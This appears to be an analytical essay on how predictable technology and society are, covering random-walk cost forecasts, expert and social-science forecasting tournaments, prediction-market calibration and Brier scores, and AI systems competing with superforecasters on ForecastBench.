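Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost in a given year, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift, which is negative when costs fall), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this random walk, a shock permanently changes the price, and later shocks add to it. The alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each year's cost as scatter around it, so that a shock in one year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

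To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then adds τ times that average to the latest value of y. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive, or because the average of the past changes was not the true drift. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K:

E[(error ÷ K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

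The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster estimating K from the same m changes, and it is close to 1 when m is large. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and at longer horizons most of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the drift.

Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, or 39%, and K was 0.24. A forecaster with data on five yearly changes would expect transistors to become 12 times cheaper over the next five years. The formula gives (4 ÷ 2) × (5 + 25 ÷ 5) = 20. Multiplying the square root of 20, which is 4.47, by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.07, or a factor of 2.9. With 20 yearly changes, the typical error would shrink to a factor of 1.9.

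The table applies the formula to four of the products, for a ten-year forecast from 20 yearly changes:

| Product | Yearly change in cost | K | Expected fall over ten years | Typical error | Error ÷ expected change, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 | 148-fold | Factor of 2.7 | 0.20 |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.83 | About 4,400-fold | Factor of 30 | 0.40 |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 0.02 | 18% | Factor of 1.09 | About 0.4 |
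| Aluminium | −2% | 0.08 | 18% | Factor of 1.39 | About 1.6 |

Forecasts of milk prices have the smallest raw error, but transistors are the most predictable relative to how much they change. For aluminium, the typical error is larger than the change, so assuming that the cost will stay the same would work about as well. All four are technical quantities, and each forecast can be checked against one published number. Their predictability still varies widely because it depends on how large the trend is compared with the noise.

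Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes, with horizons of up to 20 years. After they rescaled the errors, those for very different technologies and horizons followed the same distribution. They also found that one year's shock tends to continue into the next, which makes errors larger than the simple formula implies, so they added a correction.

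Their sample probably makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. They started with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop.

Forecasters could also use *Wright's law*, which ties cost to the total amount produced instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules and reports that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so averaging the two forecasts would remove little of the error.

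### Faster trends and shorter histories

Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier. A straight line fitted to their data gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. AI hardware has so far been steadier than this line would predict. Emberson estimated that AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, K would be about 0.93, and a one-year forecast from five yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of four. Extending Emberson's trend missed the latest year by only 27%. This may be partly because capacity is a running total of chips, which is smoother than a yearly cost.

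The short history of AI trends is a bigger problem. More frequent measurements improve estimates of the noise but not of the drift, because the average change over a period depends only on the first and last values. If a trend began in 2024, a forecaster can estimate its drift little better from two years of monthly data than from three annual figures. For a forecast three years ahead, the expected squared error has a shock term of 3 and a drift term of 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, so three-fifths of it comes from misjudging the trend.

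The formula also assumes that the drift is constant. Farmer and Lafond's data include some technologies whose trends broke, but they concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. In AI, though, a single break, the speed-up in METR's task time horizons since 2024, made a one-year forecast inaccurate.

### Experts, models and long-range forecasts

Experts have often done worse than these simple rules, even when forecasting technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with those that Moore's law and Wright's law would have given from the same starting years. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were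 closer to it. Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all cases, which Meng and colleagues attributed to changes across the energy sector, including widespread government policies.

Expert forecasts can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that, for several decades, underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three. In the 2022 tournament, participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and too pessimistic about AI benchmarks, so there is no general bias about technology that a forecaster could correct for.

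Two studies graded older, longer-range forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of nine features of published forecasts had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons and those that used quantitative methods were more accurate. Expert forecasts were the most likely to name something that eventually happened, but quantitative ones were better at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not explain why.

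*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects.

Both results are encouraging for forecasts of AI, but they depend heavily on the grading. A forecast that soldiers will "routinely use" small drones by 2020 could be right or wrong depending on which army the grader considers and how many drones count as routine. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises of this kind, partly because the forecasts are often too imprecise to judge. Leaving out the vague forecasts limits the sample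 to unusually careful writers, but including them makes the accuracy figure depend partly on how generous the graders are. Fye and colleagues tried to measure how much interpretation each forecast needed, and found that forecasts in government documents needed the most.

Neither study graded equally old forecasts about society by the same standards, so neither can show that technology is easier to forecast.

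### Social scientists' forecasts of society

The largest test of experts on society came from the Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, which published its results in 2023. It asked teams of social scientists to forecast monthly measures of American society for a year, beginning in May 2020. There were 12 measures:

- life satisfaction, and positive and negative feeling on social media
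- support for Democrats and for Republicans, and political polarisation
- explicit and implicit bias against African Americans, against Asian Americans, and about women and careers.

Each team chose which measures to forecast and received past data on them. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later, the organisers supplied new data and ran a second tournament, in which teams could update their forecasts and new teams could join. This time 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

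On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published research on the subject they were forecasting, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

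The forecast year included the worst of the pandemic and a presidential election, so it may have been unusually hard to predict. But a random walk is also hard to beat when a measure has little drift, as the aluminium example shows. National averages of attitudes usually change slowly, and most of the month-to-month movement is noise that experts can't predict.

These results don't show that society is less predictable than technology. Simple rules were as accurate as the social scientists and more accurate than the energy experts, and in the 2022 tournament the forecasters' median was no more accurate than the trend baseline. The main difference is that extending the trend is a good forecast for technologies with a strong trend, whereas for most social attitudes it is hard to improve on the latest value.

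None of the 12 measures concerned AI, but the finding fits the AI Digest survey's question about public concern, where predicting no change was also more accurate. The finding is less informative about AI adoption, which has a strong trend and is more like the cost of a new technology.

### A million forecasts on four platforms

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published by far the largest comparison of forecasts across subjects, in *PNAS*. Their data came from Metaculus and three *prediction markets* (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%. The 1,014,122 forecasts covered ten years and 12 subjects, with horizons from hours to years.

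The forecasts were well calibrated overall. The preprint *The knowability of the future* states that calibration appeared early, while information was still scarce, and held across platforms and subjects despite systematic biases. Calibration was already visible a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. After that, forecasts became more accurate mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen.

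NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events in elections. The direction of the bias therefore did not separate technology from social and political subjects.

The overestimates may not be caused by anything specific to technology. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) describes earlier work by Page and Clemen, who found that markets overprice long shots and underprice favourites, and that this bias grows with the time left until the event. If technology and conflict questions are mostly about unlikely events, such as a breakthrough or an invasion before a certain date, this bias alone could produce the overestimates.

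Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, replied that calibration is a poor standard because forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without being informative.

Decker recommends Brier scores, which we can split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

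*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. *Separation* measures how well the forecaster sorted likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between how often events happened at each stated probability and how often they happened overall. *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. If a fraction o of the events happen, it equals o × (1 − o).

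Two sets of forecasts can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ in skill, as an invented example shows. In politics, half the events happen. Forecasters give half of all the events an 80% chance and the rest 20%, so separation is 0.3² = 0.09 and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. In technology, a tenth of the events happen and forecasters give every event a 10% chance, so separation is zero and the Brier score is 0.09. The technology forecasts have the better Brier score but no skill compared with the historical rate, while the political forecasts have a skill of 0.36.

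In his own analysis, Decker found that markets were more accurate than nearly every other forecast he compared them with, including Uppsala University's model of combat deaths. The exception was sports, where betting odds were just as accurate. He did not find that markets with more money in them were consistently more accurate.

Platforms gave technological events too much probability, but this general bias is a bad guide to AI. Forecasters in the AI tournaments and surveys mostly expected benchmark scores to rise too slowly, so correcting their forecasts for the general bias would usually have made them worse. The correction might have helped with predictions that companies would deploy a technology by a certain date, such as the executives' promises about self-driving cars that Brooks collected.

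### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, which makes it easier to compare types of question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that compares two types. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. A program generates them from a template, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. *Market questions* come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and often concern one-off events.

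In ForecastBench's first round, in 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than every AI system, and the best systems only matched members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with a tie than a win.

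AI therefore caught up on questions with a data series only about two months earlier than on market questions. The institute suggested that AI has an advantage on data-series questions because looking up a lot of data helps to answer them, whereas market questions often need judgement about new situations. The two types do not correspond to technical and societal questions, because most of the data series measure economies, markets and conflicts. If anything, the results suggest that AI systems can forecast societal outcomes as well as the best people when there is a good historical record.

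Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. One is that market questions and dataset questions overlap. The institute's examples of market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Anyone with temperature records or goal-scoring statistics can treat these as dataset questions. The overlap makes it harder to tell whether AI has learned to judge new situations or is still mostly extrapolating from data.

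The superforecasters' answers also date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment argues that teams that discuss and revise theirs would do better. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the old answers becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A third problem is that AI systems can copy market forecasts. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Until a market question was resolved, the benchmark's original rules scored each forecast by its distance from the crowd's forecast, so a system that repeated the crowd's number would score very well.

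Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market at forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Superforecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the difference in accuracy on a single question is tiny. A 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a 100% forecast.

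Its strongest evidence for human forecasters, that Metaculus's professionals had beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest, is already out of date. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

It is less clear whether this skill extends to AI's effects on society. Questions about those effects are often conditional on how capable AI becomes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now testing cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, which is impossible with a real economy.

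Alexander also calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, although some experts deny that there is a problem. In his account, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. It solved one in September, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, even though the question was technical and the answer came within months.
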